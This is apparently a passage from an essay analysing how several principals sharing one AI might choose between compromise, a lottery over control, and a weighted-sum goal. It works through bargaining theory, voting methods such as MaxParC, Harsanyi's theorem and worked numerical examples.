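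The gain depends on how much the two sides' needs differ. If the proportions were 55 and 45 percent, the same trade would be worth only 55 to each. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect some differences to last even in a technologically mature civilisation. Some groups might want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Some might care more about our solar system than about distant galaxies, or want their resources sooner.

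The same kind of trade is possible between decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give a million dollars to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in two moral theories. A utilitarian theory finds it slightly better to kill the one person and much better to spend the money on extinction risk. A common-sense theory finds it much worse to kill and slightly better to help the homeless. The paper gives these values:

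| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, give to extinction risk | +10 | −10 |
| Let two die, give to extinction risk | +9 | +9 |
| Kill one, give to the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, give to the homeless | −10 | +10 |

A fair lottery over control is worth 0 under both theories. A compromise that follows each theory on the choice that matters most under that theory is worth +9 under both, which is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. This compromise is better than the lottery under both theories at any odds between 5 and 95 percent.

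Jenny finds the compromise only by looking at both choices together. If she flips a separate coin for each, the expected value is again 0 for both theories. Applying Nash's bargaining solution to one choice at a time gives her those same two coin flips, while applying it to both together gives her the compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a fault in using the rule for moral uncertainty, since people can't consider every decision of their lives at once. Principals who share an AI have the same problem, but they can at least agree on a policy for many decisions before the AI starts work. Heitzig and Simmons similarly remark that few newlyweds would flip a coin to decide which spouse should be the household's dictator. Flipping a coin for each everyday decision would be better, but it would still never lead the couple to a plan they both like.

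### A policy on a line

Some decisions have only one dimension. *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (Feldman and Wilf, 2011) mentions students in a classroom who each have a favourite temperature for the air conditioner. A shared AI's principals might disagree in the same way about how cautious it should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The principals have nothing to divide and no second issue to trade, so whether a compromise is better than a lottery depends on how fast each principal's loss grows as the policy moves away from that principal's ideal.

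Suppose one principal wants a policy of 0 and the other wants 1, and each has a loss equal to the square of the policy's distance from what they want. The midpoint gives each a loss of 0.25. A fair lottery gives each an equal chance of losing 0 or 1, so their expected loss is 0.5, twice as much. If the principal at 0 has an 80 percent chance of winning, the matching compromise is a policy of 0.2. It reduces that principal's expected loss from 0.2 to 0.04 and the other's from 0.8 to 0.64.

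If the loss equals the distance, the compromise has no advantage, because each principal loses 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.5 on average in the lottery. If the loss grows with the square root of the distance, so that the first small departure adds the most loss, each principal loses 0.71 at the midpoint and both prefer the lottery.

Political scientists disagree about which loss function fits voters. *Linear and quadratic utility loss functions in voting behavior research* (Singh, 2014) explains that some models of elections use plain distance and others use its square. It makes a theoretical argument for plain distance and compares the two using data from 20 countries. If that argument is right and carries over to the principals of an AI, two principals at opposite ends of a scale gain nothing by compromising at the midpoint.

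A third principal can change this. Suppose that three principals want policies of 0, 0.5 and 1, and that each one's loss is the distance between the policy it wants and the policy chosen. If a lottery gives each an equal chance of control, the expected loss is 0.5 for each of the outer two and 0.33 for the middle one. A certain policy of 0.5 also gives the outer two a loss of 0.5 each, but the middle one loses nothing. The compromise therefore Pareto-dominates the lottery, although only the middle principal gains from it.

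### Serving two aims with the same resources

The trade of planets for stars is a *partition*, a compromise that gives each principal a separate share to use as it likes. In a *hybrid outcome*, the same resources serve several principals' aims at once. Forethought calls two moral views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully, even though the best use of them on one view is mostly worthless on the other. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

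If each side found this society 90 percent as good as its own ideal, both would prefer it to the lottery at any odds between 10 and 90 percent. If returns to resources were linear, splitting the resources equally would give each side only 50 percent of the value of its ideal. A principal that insisted on a separate share would miss most of the possible gain.

In Tomasik's version of a hybrid, one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. The paperclip maximizer is twice as likely to win control, so the lottery is worth 0.67 to it and 0.33 to its rival. Somebody then invents a staple with room for paperclips inside. The staple maximizer has no reason of its own to fill its staples, but it could offer to. Suppose a factory for filled staples makes as many staples as before, plus half as many paperclips as a paperclip factory of the same size.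 If each kind of factory gets half of the resources, the outcome is worth 0.75 to the paperclip maximizer and 0.5 to the staple maximizer. The staple maximizer also gains leverage, because the new design is a kind of staple. It could ask for up to two-thirds of the resources without leaving the paperclip maximizer worse off than in the lottery.

Two views can seem similar and still have no good hybrid. Forethought gives the example of two people who value spiritual worship above all but worship different gods. They agree that nobody can worship both gods in one act, so they have little to offer each other. Either could probably make a better deal with someone who cares mostly about the environment. Forethought mentions a possible "narcissism of small differences", in which views gain least from compromise when they agree about which part of the world matters but not about what to do with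 it.

Forethought is also pessimistic about hybrids between views with linear returns. If each view's ideal use of resources is very specific, an outcome that tries to serve both may be poor by the standards of each. The filled staples avoid this problem only because the paperclips inside them use no extra resources. Some real aims could be like that. Making an AI's advice both accurate and polite, for example, may require giving up very little of either. But when an optimizer as capable as an advanced AI pushes two aims to their limits, small differences in design may matter more and more, and fewer hybrids will serve both aims with almost no loss to either.

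### When every middle option is poor

A frontier can also bend inward, below the straight line between its corners. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, consider two parties with three possible outcomes. One outcome is worth 1 to the first party and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and the middle one is worth less than 0.5 to each. If the middle outcome is worth 0.4 to each, a coin toss between the two extremes is better for both, because it is worth 0.5 to each on average. The parties should give the middle outcome no chance, because shifting any of its probability equally to the two extremes makes both better off.

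A forum post, *Total utilitarianism is fine*, says that points in such a hollow lie in a "dip". It argues against the intuition that the parties should still take the middle option because it is fairer. The utilities already reflect how each party feels about risk, so if both prefer the coin toss, an outsider who imposes the middle option is imposing caution that neither wants.

The parties can also hold a lottery between compromises instead of between the two extremes of full control. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) shows that when the parties may use lotteries over any of their options, the utility possibility frontier never bends inward, because every mixture of two options lies on the line between them. Suppose the only good compromises are lopsided, with one worth 0.9 to the first principal and 0.4 to the second, and the other worth 0.4 and 0.9. Neither compromise is better for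 both principals than an even lottery over full control, since one of them would get 0.4 instead of 0.5. But a fair coin toss between the two compromises is worth 0.65 to both, so principals who can't find a certain compromise may still do much better than a lottery over full control.

### Choosing a point on the frontier

When the frontier bulges, there are usually many compromises that beat the lottery. With Tomasik's formula and an 80 percent chance that the ecologists win, both sides would accept any compromise that gives the welfarists between 20 and about 45 and the ecologists between 80 and 96. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives the welfarists about 33 and the ecologists about 89.

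Peitler prefers a rule that rescales each side's utility so that its fallback is 0 and its best acceptable outcome is 1, then picks the highest total. On the same frontier, this gives about 32 and 90, so the choice between the two rules hardly matters. Each side's odds of winning matter much more. If the odds were equal, Nash's solution would give the welfarists 61 and the ecologists 63.

Both rules require somebody to know the principals' utilities, and principals may lie about them. If an AI set its caution level at the average of what its principals said they wanted, anyone could pull the result their way by exaggerating. Feldman and Wilf analyse a partly random remedy, which uses the average half the time and the stated ideal of one randomly drawn participant the other half. With ten participants, someone who exaggerates by 0.1 moves the average by 0.01 in the direction they want. But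 when the procedure draws a participant, they also have a one-in-ten chance of getting a policy 0.1 away from their true ideal. For people whose loss equals the distance between the policy and their ideal, the expected gain and loss cancel out, so they have no reason to lie. However, the expected sum of squared distances is 1.5 times as high as it would be with the true average. Feldman and Wilf prove that no other lie-proof procedure can guarantee a lower ratio.

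MaxParC, Heitzig and Simmons's voting method for larger groups, uses the lottery as a threat. Voters rate every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 13 means that the voter will approve the option if less than 13 percent of voters don't approve it. The method then draws one ballot at random, and among the options approved on that ballot, the one with the most approvals overall wins. If everybody rates a compromise above zero, everybody approves it and it wins for certain. Otherwise, the method works something like a random dictatorship, and that prospect gives each faction a reason to support a compromise it likes almost as much as its favourite.

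In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, average voter satisfaction was 61 percent under MaxParC, 57 percent under a plain random ballot, and about 67 percent under most of the majority methods. MaxParC's four-point gain over the random ballot is an average over cases with much room for compromise and cases with little. Majority methods scored higher partly because they can ignore minorities, and a principal that expected to be in the minority would be unlikely to accept that.

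Echenique and Núñez's "multimatum" is a procedure for exactly two parties. It scores a policy for each party by the share of all possible policies that the party does not prefer to it. The compromise is the policy that maximizes the lower of the two scores. If the policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and each party's favorite is at a different end, the compromise is the midpoint.

The parties reach the midpoint through an offer and a counteroffer. The first party, at 0, proposes a set of policies. The second party, at 1, either picks one of them or rejects the set and proposes another at least as large, from which the first party must choose. If the first party offers only the policies from 0 to 0.1, the second can reply with those from 0.9 to 1, and the first party then has to settle for 0.9. If the first party offers everything from 0 to 0.5, the second can get 0.5 by accepting and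 no more than 0.5 by making a counteroffer. The first party can't do better than this, so the result is 0.5. An arbitrator can enforce the procedure without knowing what either party wants.

The procedure does not account for the odds, though. Suppose the party at 0 has an 80 percent chance of winning the lottery and losses are squared. This party loses 0.25 at the midpoint but only 0.2 on average in the lottery, so it would refuse to take part. The parties could adjust for this by giving some policies more weight than others when they measure the size of a set. Echenique and Núñez prove that suitable weights can turn any efficient policy into the compromise, as long as neither party already has its ideal. But the parties would have to agree on the weights before they began, and each would want weights that favour it.

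## The case for a lottery: when chance serves every party better

A guaranteed share beats a chance at everything because of the way a principal's utility curves, and if the curve bends the other way, the result is reversed. Tomasik's agent who values a happy brain by the square of its size is the simplest case. Let *M* be all the matter that anyone could use. A brain built from all of it is worth *M*² to this agent, while a brain built from half of it is worth only a quarter as much:

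(*M*/2)² = *M*²/4

A coin flip for all the matter is worth ½ × *M*², twice as much as a guaranteed half. If full control is worth 1, the coin flip is worth 0.5 and the guaranteed half is worth 0.25.

Now suppose this agent's rival has the same kind of utility function but wants the matter for something else. (If both wanted large happy brains, they could build one together and would have nothing to settle.) If the first agent gets a share *s* and the rival gets the rest, their utilities add up to

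*s*² + (1 − *s*)² = 1 − 2*s*(1 − *s*)

Suppose each of two agents has a utility equal to the square of its share. If they divide control, their utilities add up to less than 1 unless one of them takes everything. Under a lottery over control, each agent's expected utility equals its chance of winning, so the two add up to 1. Any division that gives both agents something therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than the lottery would, whatever the odds. A division in proportion to the odds is worse for both. At odds of 70 to 30, the shares are worth 0.49 and 0.09, while the lottery is worth 0.7 and 0.3.

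Such agents should also hold one big draw instead of several small ones. With squared utility and even odds, one draw for everything is worth 0.5 to each agent, two draws, each for half, are worth 0.375, and four draws, each for a quarter, are worth 0.31. For principals with square-root utility, by contrast, splitting the draw brings most of the benefit of a compromise.

Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists have diminishing returns because they can satisfy their most important concerns first, so each later concern matters less. An agent can have increasing returns only if its aims don't come in such an order, for example because each piece of matter makes the others more valuable. One such agent doesn't rule out a deal, since a principal with square-root utility can still offer it a large enough share that both prefer the compromise. The lottery is better when the principals who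 like risk outweigh those who dislike it.

### A minimum that only one side can reach

A principal can prefer a lottery without liking risk in general, for example, if it has a *threshold value*, under which any outcome is worthless until the principal's share reaches some minimum. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a post to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) imagined one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. Two principals with these aims who shared one AI would face the same payoffs. The table gives the paperclip side's utility first, on the assumption that a side with full control always reaches its target.

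| Outcome | Each side needs 60% | Each side needs 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 60% paperclips, 40% staples | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 75% paperclips, 25% staples | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Fair coin for full control | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

With a threshold of 60 percent, the even split leaves both sides as badly off as a war that destroys everything, so the coin toss is better for both. Under any other split, at most one side can reach its minimum. Dai concludes that each AI would agree to merge only if the merger gave it close to a 50 percent chance of success. A merged AI that maximized the sum of their utilities would not give both AIs that chance, because it would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed.

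With a threshold of 30 percent, the even split gives both sides everything they want, with 40 percent of the universe to spare. A coin toss would halve each side's expected utility. A threshold therefore favours the lottery only when the two sides' minimums add up to more than the whole. If one side needs 60 percent, a guaranteed division can satisfy both when the other needs 40 percent, but not when it needs 41.

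With more than two principals, a lottery can be the best choice even when full control is the wrong prize. Suppose three principals each need 40 percent of the universe. No division satisfies all three, and a lottery over full control gives each a one-in-three chance of success. If they instead draw lots to decide who gets nothing and divide the universe between the other two, each has a two-in-three chance.

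If there really is nothing between one side's victory and the other's, ordinary bargaining leads to the lottery too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this for a person torn between two moral theories and two options, where each theory prefers a different option. Suppose that the person has confidence *p* in the first theory, that each theory's fallback is its worst outcome, and that the two theories bargain over the chance *q* that the first gets its way. Their utilities are then *q* and 1 − *q*. The version of Nash's rule that weights each theory by the person's confidence in it picks the *q* that maximizes

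*q*ᵖ × (1 − *q*)¹⁻ᵖ

The maximum is at *q* = *p*. With 60 percent confidence in the first theory, the bargain gives that theory a 60 percent chance and the other a 40 percent chance, the same as the lottery over control. Dai's two AIs are in this position because every division either is wasted on both or succeeds completely for one and fails completely for the other.

### Sharing goods that nobody can cut up

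Economists have long recommended lotteries for allocating dormitory rooms, school places and committee seats, which can't be divided and which the organisers don't want to sell. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) designed a procedure for such cases in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*. One of their examples has three people and three jobs, A, B and C, with one place in each. All three people value A at 100 and C at 0, but the first two value B at 10 and the third values it at 80.

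Any fixed assignment treats the first two people differently, although their preferences are identical. A simple remedy is to draw lots for the order in which people choose. All three rank the jobs A, B, C, so each has an equal chance of ending up with each job. This lottery gives the first two people an expected utility of about 37 each and the third 60. But all three would do better if the third person got B outright and the other two tossed a coin for A, which would raise the expected utilities to 50, 50 and 80. According to Budish, Che and colleagues (2013), it is well known that lotteries over the order of choice can be wasteful in this way.

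Hylland and Zeckhauser's procedure finds the better lottery by setting up an artificial market. Everyone reports how much they value each job and receives an equal budget of tokens that have no other use. The organisers then set a price for a chance at each job. They buy each person the mix of chances that person would like best, within the budget and with the chances adding up to 1. If people want more chances at a job than there are places, the organisers adjust the prices and try again. In the example, if each person has one token, the market clears when A costs two tokens, B costs one and C is free. The first two people each buy half a chance of A and make up the rest with half a chance of C. The third could buy the same mix but prefers to spend the whole token on B. The organisers then hold a draw that fills every job exactly and gives each person the chances they bought.

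Hylland and Zeckhauser prove that such prices always exist, and that no other set of lotteries would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. With equal budgets, nobody envies another participant's lottery, because they could have bought it themselves. Calculating the prices can be hard. In *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*, Liu, Tao and Yan (2026) prove that finding them exactly is, in general, as hard as finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game. They also give a fast approximation method that leaves each participant at most about 0.076 short, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the best lottery they could have bought.

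For principals who share an AI, lying is a bigger problem than calculation. The procedure encourages honesty when there are many participants, because then hardly anyone can affect the prices. But a shared AI may have only two or three principals, and Hylland and Zeckhauser give another three-person example in which one person does better by exaggerating how much they like the second-best job.

These lotteries are also much narrower than a lottery over control. In the job example, the third person doesn't gamble at all, and the other two gamble only over A and C, because they want the same job and can't both have it. The coin toss treats those two equally, but it isn't better for everyone than a fixed assignment, since anyone who would have got A for certain loses by it. It is better for everyone than a cruder lottery, and a draw that gives one principal full control of an AI is among the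 crudest possible.

### A draw that brings about the compromise

A lottery can also help principals even if they never hold it. When a group looks for a consensus, its members compare each proposal with what will happen if the talks fail. If the fallback is a majority vote, the majority has an incentive to let the talks fail. If the fallback is the status quo, its supporters can refuse every proposal. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, propose a lottery as the fallback instead.

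In their basic method, each voter fills in two ballots, one naming an option the voter would accept as a consensus and the other naming the voter's favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, the organisers draw one of the favourite ballots at random and follow it, which is called a random ballot.

Suppose 55 percent of voters favour A and 45 percent favour B. Each group values its favourite at 1, the other group's favourite at 0 and a third option, C, at 0.8.

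| Outcome | Voters who favour A (55%) | Voters who favour B (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, by majority vote | 1 | 0 |
| Random ballot | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| C, by consensus | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the fallback is a majority vote, the larger group can block C and get 1 instead of 0.8. If the fallback is a random ballot, blocking C reduces the larger group's expected utility from 0.8 to 0.55 and the smaller group's from 0.8 to 0.45, so both groups have good reason to agree on C. The larger group would prefer C as long as it had less than 80 percent of the voters. If C were worth only 0.5 to each group, the larger group would insist on the random ballot.

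Heitzig and Simmons prove that if everyone prefers C to the draw and nothing else is better for everyone than C, no group of voters can gain by abandoning an agreement on C, even if they coordinate their ballots. But the voters have to find C first. If several of them name something else on the consensus ballot, no single voter can secure C by changing their own ballot, and the group ends up with a lottery even though everyone prefers C.

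The consensus ballot is essential because, as Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) point out in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, a random ballot alone gives voters no reason to support a compromise, even if it is everybody's second choice. In the example, if one of 100 voters who favour A or B names C instead, one percentage point of the chance of winning moves from that voter's favourite to C. This lowers the voter's expected utility by 0.002 and persuades nobody else to follow. The voter would gladly give up that point if everyone else did the same, and the consensus ballot lets voters make this conditional promise.

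Requiring full consensus also lets one eccentric voter force a lottery on everyone. Heitzig and Simmons instead let voters say how many others must join before they will support a compromise. In an example with ten voters, six favour A and four favour B. Nine of them prefer either of two compromises, C and D, to a random ballot, but one who favours B does not. The nine agree to pool their chances if 90 percent of the group takes part. The result is a 60 percent chance of D, a 30 percent chance of C and a 10 percent chance of B, so the holdout keeps a fair chance of B but can't stop the others from compromising.

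Whether a good compromise exists depends heavily on the number of options. Heitzig and Simmons simulated voters and options scattered at random over a range of possible policies, and identified the option that the most voters preferred to a random ballot. With 100 voters and three options on a single scale, an average of 71 percent of voters preferred that option to the random ballot if their losses grew in proportion to distance, and 77 percent if losses grew with the square of distance. With 24 options, the averages rose to 92 percent and, after rounding, 100 percent. When the voters and options clustered around two opposing positions, the averages for 24 options were 79 and 98 percent, so about a fifth of a polarized group with linear losses would still prefer the random ballot. Principals who have considered only a few policies may think they need a lottery when they need to consider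 more options.

### The moral parliament's imaginary lottery

Philosophers have used the same device for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggested that the person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of being chosen. This belief keeps a majority from ignoring everyone else. But Bostrom has the parliament always choose the option with the most votes, to avoid the drawback of a real draw.

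Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the proposal and call the voting rule "proportional chances voting". The arithmetic is similar to that of random dictatorship, but they distinguish the two because the delegates bargain before they vote, so the winning ballot may already be a vote for a compromise.

In one of Newberry and Ord's examples, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her 100 delegates care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty care about the welfare of vertebrates, ten about the welfare of all animals, and twenty think that eating pork is always wrong. If the delegates all voted for their favourites, the pork pie would have a 40 percent chance, and the other sixty would do a lot to reduce it. The forty are easy to win over because they lose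 little if Kira enjoys her dinner slightly less. The ten who care about all animals have a similar reason to argue against the clams. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which few delegates would put first but none strongly opposes. The example gives no utilities, so their prediction is a judgement about how the bargaining would go.

The trick works only because the delegates are imaginary. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that members of a real parliament would eventually notice that the option with the most votes always won. In the example of A, B and C, the 55 percent would then vote for A and stop bargaining. Principals who share an AI would need a real lottery if they fail to agree, and they would have to accept that an option with very little support might win.

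Heitzig and colleagues do not recommend going that far with important decisions. They propose their methods for groups that make frequent decisions, none of them momentous, and exclude large, infrequent elections of representatives. Handing over control of a powerful AI is among the most momentous decisions a group could make, and the principals may make it only once, with no later draws to even out bad luck.

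They also tested whether people would accept chance in voting. In an online experiment, 616 participants voted in groups of five on how to divide money, first by plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins, and then by MaxParC, the method in which voters make their approval conditional on other people's. Given a choice between the two, 32 percent chose MaxParC, compared with the roughly 45 percent that the researchers predicted for purely self-interested and rational players. Participants whose interests more often matched the majority's were more likely to choose plurality voting. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more risk-averse participants were less likely to choose plurality voting. The stakes were a few dollars, but likely winners would have reason to prefer plurality voting at any stakes, because a principal that expects to win a vote gives something up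 by agreeing to a lottery as the fallback.

### How poor the middle has to be

A comment under *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with two evenly matched theories and a lopsided middle option, which the first theory rates at 0.9 and the second at 0.4. The second would refuse it for certain, because a fair coin toss is worth 0.5. But a draw with a two-thirds chance of the middle option and a one-third chance of the second theory's ideal is worth the same to both:

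first theory: ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0 = 0.6

second theory: ⅔ × 0.4 + ⅓ × 1 = 0.6

Both prefer this to the coin toss, so a middle option that fails on its own can still replace most of the gamble.

A lottery for full control can therefore compete with guaranteed compromises only when none of them gives every principal at least what it expects from the lottery. In the example of A, B and C, C would have to be worth less than 0.55 to the larger group or less than 0.45 to the smaller one. Even then, a lottery between compromises, or one that decides only who goes without, may be better for everyone than a lottery for full control.

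Principals with linear returns have no reason to insist on the lottery either, since they are indifferent between a guaranteed share and an equal chance of getting everything. If they differ even slightly in which resources they want most, as when the paperclip makers want planets and their rivals want stars, both will prefer a compromise.

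## The case for maximizing a weighted sum, and why it can give one party everything

Principals who share an AI can give it one goal that combines theirs and let it work out the policy, including whether to use a compromise or a lottery. According to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, that goal has to be a *weighted sum*. The AI multiplies each principal's utility by a fixed weight, adds the results, and does whatever makes the total highest. This AI will divide resources between the principals if their returns diminish quickly, but if their returns are close to linear, it may give everything to one of them, an outcome economists call a *corner solution*.

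### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has two premises. First, the AI and all its principals must have preferences over gambles that obey expected utility theory. Second, the AI must respect agreement among the principals, which means it must rank one prospect at least as high as another if every principal does, and strictly higher if at least one of them also prefers it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with apples and strawberries, and their steps work just as well for two principals, Ann and Bob, whose utilities run from 0 to 1. Take a policy worth *a* to Ann and *b* to Bob, and compare two coin flips:

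- On heads the AI follows the policy, and on tails both principals get 0.
- On heads Ann gets *a* and Bob gets 0, and on tails Ann gets 0 and Bob gets *b*.

Each flip is worth *a*/2 to Ann and *b*/2 to Bob, so the AI must be indifferent between them. If *U* is the AI's own utility and *U*(0, 0) is 0, then

*U*(*a*, *b*) = *U*(*a*, 0) + *U*(0, *b*)

Ann is also indifferent between getting *a* for sure and having a chance *a* of her best outcome, while Bob gets 0 either way. So *U*(*a*, 0) equals *a* × *U*(1, 0), and the same reasoning applies to Bob. Therefore

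*U*(*a*, *b*) = *w*₁ × *a* + *w*₂ × *b*

where *w*₁ is the value that the AI puts on complete success for Ann and complete failure for Bob, and *w*₂ is the value it puts on the reverse. This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann could occur alongside any outcome for Bob. The theorem holds without that assumption, but then more than one set of weights may fit the AI's preferences.

In *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alex Mennen applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Mennen addresses readers who dislike adding up utilities and would rather have an AI that also cares about equality, and warns that such an AI could make a choice that everyone opposes.

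Suppose two principals can have a utility of 0.5 each for certain, or a coin flip that gives one of them 1 and the other 0.1. The flip has an expected utility of 0.55 for each, so both prefer it. An AI that favours equality by adding up the square roots of their utilities scores the sure thing at 1.41 and the flip at 1.32, so it chooses the sure thing even though both prefer the flip. Mennen thinks that equality matters because people are risk-averse, and that their utility functions already reflect this.

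The argument rules out many goals for an AI but still allows one party to dominate. As acknowledged in the discussion under the post, an AI that adopts one person's utility function passes Mennen's test, because it maximizes a weighted sum in which everyone else has a weight of 0. The stricter premise in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version excludes weights of exactly 0 but still allows weights of one in a million.

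Weighted sums also appeal to engineers. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that two AIs could cooperate by building a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities and giving it everything they own. They would then need to check only once that the new AI has the agreed goal, whereas if they traded, they would have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi to justify adding up users' utilities when developers train a language model on human feedback, but notes that its utilities cover only outcomes that are certain, while Harsanyi's cover gambles. This matters because every step of the proof above is about gambles.

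### How a weighted sum divides resources

Suppose the AI divides a stock *R* among the principals, and principal *i* gets *r*ᵢ. The AI maximizes

Σ *w*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ), with the shares adding up to *R*

Let *u*ᵢ′ be the utility that principal *i* gains from one more small unit. If *w*₁ × *u*₁′ is larger than *w*₂ × *u*₂′, the AI can raise the weighted sum by moving a unit from the second principal to the first. It keeps moving units until the two products are equal or the second principal has nothing left.

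With logarithmic utility, *u*ᵢ′ is 1/*r*ᵢ. The products are equal when *r*ᵢ is proportional to *w*ᵢ, so each principal's share equals its weight. A broader family of utility functions has the form

*u*(*r*) = *r*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ measures how fast returns diminish. Square-root utility has a γ of 0.5, linear utility has a γ of 0, and the logarithm fills the gap at 1. Here *u*′ is *r*^(−γ), which makes each share proportional to *w*ᵢ^(1/γ). The table gives the resulting percentages for two principals with the same γ.

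| How fast returns diminish | Weights 51 and 49 | Weights 55 and 45 | Weights 80 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 50.5 / 49.5 | 52.5 / 47.5 | 67 / 33 |
| γ = 1 (logarithm) | 51 / 49 | 55 / 45 | 80 / 20 |
| γ = 0.5 (square root) | 52 / 48 | 60 / 40 | 94 / 6 |
| γ = 0.1 | 60 / 40 | 88 / 12 | nearly 100 / 0 |
| γ = 0.01 | 98 / 2 | nearly 100 / 0 | nearly 100 / 0 |
| γ = 0 (linear) | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

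As γ falls, small differences in weight lead the AI to divide resources more unequally. When the weights are nearly equal, each extra percentage point of weight gives a party about 1/γ more percentage points of the resources, so at a γ of 0.1, one extra point of weight gives it about ten more points of resources.

Setting the weights equal to the odds of the lottery that the sum replaces can leave one principal worse off than the lottery would. With square-root utility, both principals do better than in the lottery. But with odds of 55 to 45 and a γ of 0.1, the weaker principal gets a 12 percent share, which is worth 0.15 to it, while its 45 percent chance of controlling everything is worth 0.45, so it would refuse. Shares of 55 and 45 percent would give the two principals 0.58 and 0.49, which is better than the lottery for both, but to reach that split by maximizing a sum, the AI would need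 weights of about 50.5 and 49.5. At these odds, weights that match the odds leave the weaker principal worse off than the lottery whenever γ is below about 0.28.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose one principal has linear utility and the other is risk-averse, with square-root utility, and both utilities are scaled from 0 to 1. Equal weights then give the linear principal 75 units out of 100 and the risk-averse principal 25. Those 25 units are worth 0.5 to the risk-averse principal, the same as a fair coin toss for control, so the linear principal gets the whole gain from compromise.

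### Flat frontiers

When two principals with linear returns divide a fixed stock, their utilities are *s* and 1 − *s*, so the utility possibility frontier is a straight line. With equal weights, every point on this line gives the same total, and the AI is indifferent between an even split, a 90–10 split and giving everything to either principal. With unequal weights, it gives everything to the principal with the higher weight, so no choice of weights makes it strictly prefer the even split.

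*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the geometry for a language model whose users have linear utilities. Each user's preferences are an arrow, and the model with the highest weighted sum is the one that lies furthest in the direction of the arrows' weighted average. If two users want exactly opposite things and have weights of 55 and 45 percent, the average is a tenth as long as the first user's arrow but points the same way. Only the direction determines which model is best, so the choice is the same as it would be if the second user didn't exist.

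Even with linear returns, maximizing a weighted sum doesn't always give one party everything. In Tomasik's example of planets and stars, the paperclip makers get all the planets and their rivals get all the stars at any weights between 20 and 80 percent. One party tends to get everything when both want the same resources in the same, or nearly the same, proportions.

Critch notes that when the frontier has a flat piece, or *facet*, the weights may determine only which facet the AI ends up on, not where on it, and some points may be worse for one principal than its fallback. Critch suggests altering the principals' utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves and each point has its own weights. But by the formula for the shares, if the alteration amounts to a γ of 0.01, principals who want a 60–40 split have to set the weights at about 50.1 and 49.9, and a small error in measuring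 anyone's utility would push the AI to one end of the facet.

Such ties occur in practice. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how language models behave in strategic situations, scores models by total utility. In Chicken, a game in which each player hopes the other will back down, mutual cooperation and an outcome in which one player gives way often tie for the highest total, so both get the same score.

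### Why the weaker side refuses to merge

Less than two months after *trade or merge?*, Dai used the example of the paperclip and staple makers, who each need 60 percent of the universe, to show why an AI might refuse such a merger. Suppose a merged AI with equal weights could make enough paperclips with probability 0.90 or enough staples with probability 0.88. It would make paperclips, because that gives a total of 0.90, while a coin toss between the two projects would give their average, 0.89.

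The same thing happens whatever the numbers. An expected-utility maximizer values a lottery at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, which is never higher than the value of the best one. If the options tie, the AI may be indifferent to a coin toss, but it never prefers one. Without a coin toss, the staple side has no chance of getting its way, so it won't agree to the merger if it knows the probabilities beforehand.

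A comment under Mennen's post gives the example of six people who all want the same slice of pie. Most people think rolling a die is fair. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum can't do better by rolling the die than by giving the slice to one of the six, and if one of them likes pie a little more than the rest, rolling is strictly worse than giving that person the slice. Philosophers who reject expected utility theory for choices that affect several people often have cases like this in mind.

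Dai raised the problem again in the discussion of Mennen's post. This time each side needed 90 percent of the universe, and without a shared AI they would fight, each with a 30 percent chance of winning. Dai proposed that the AI should leave nobody worse off in expected utility than they would be without it. Any draw that gives each side at least a 30 percent chance of winning, such as a fair coin toss, meets this requirement. Certain victory for one side doesn't, because the other side's chance drops from 30 percent to zero. The AI would therefore have to prefer the draw to both of its possible results, which is inconsistent with Mennen's first axiom, which requires the AI to maximize expected utility.

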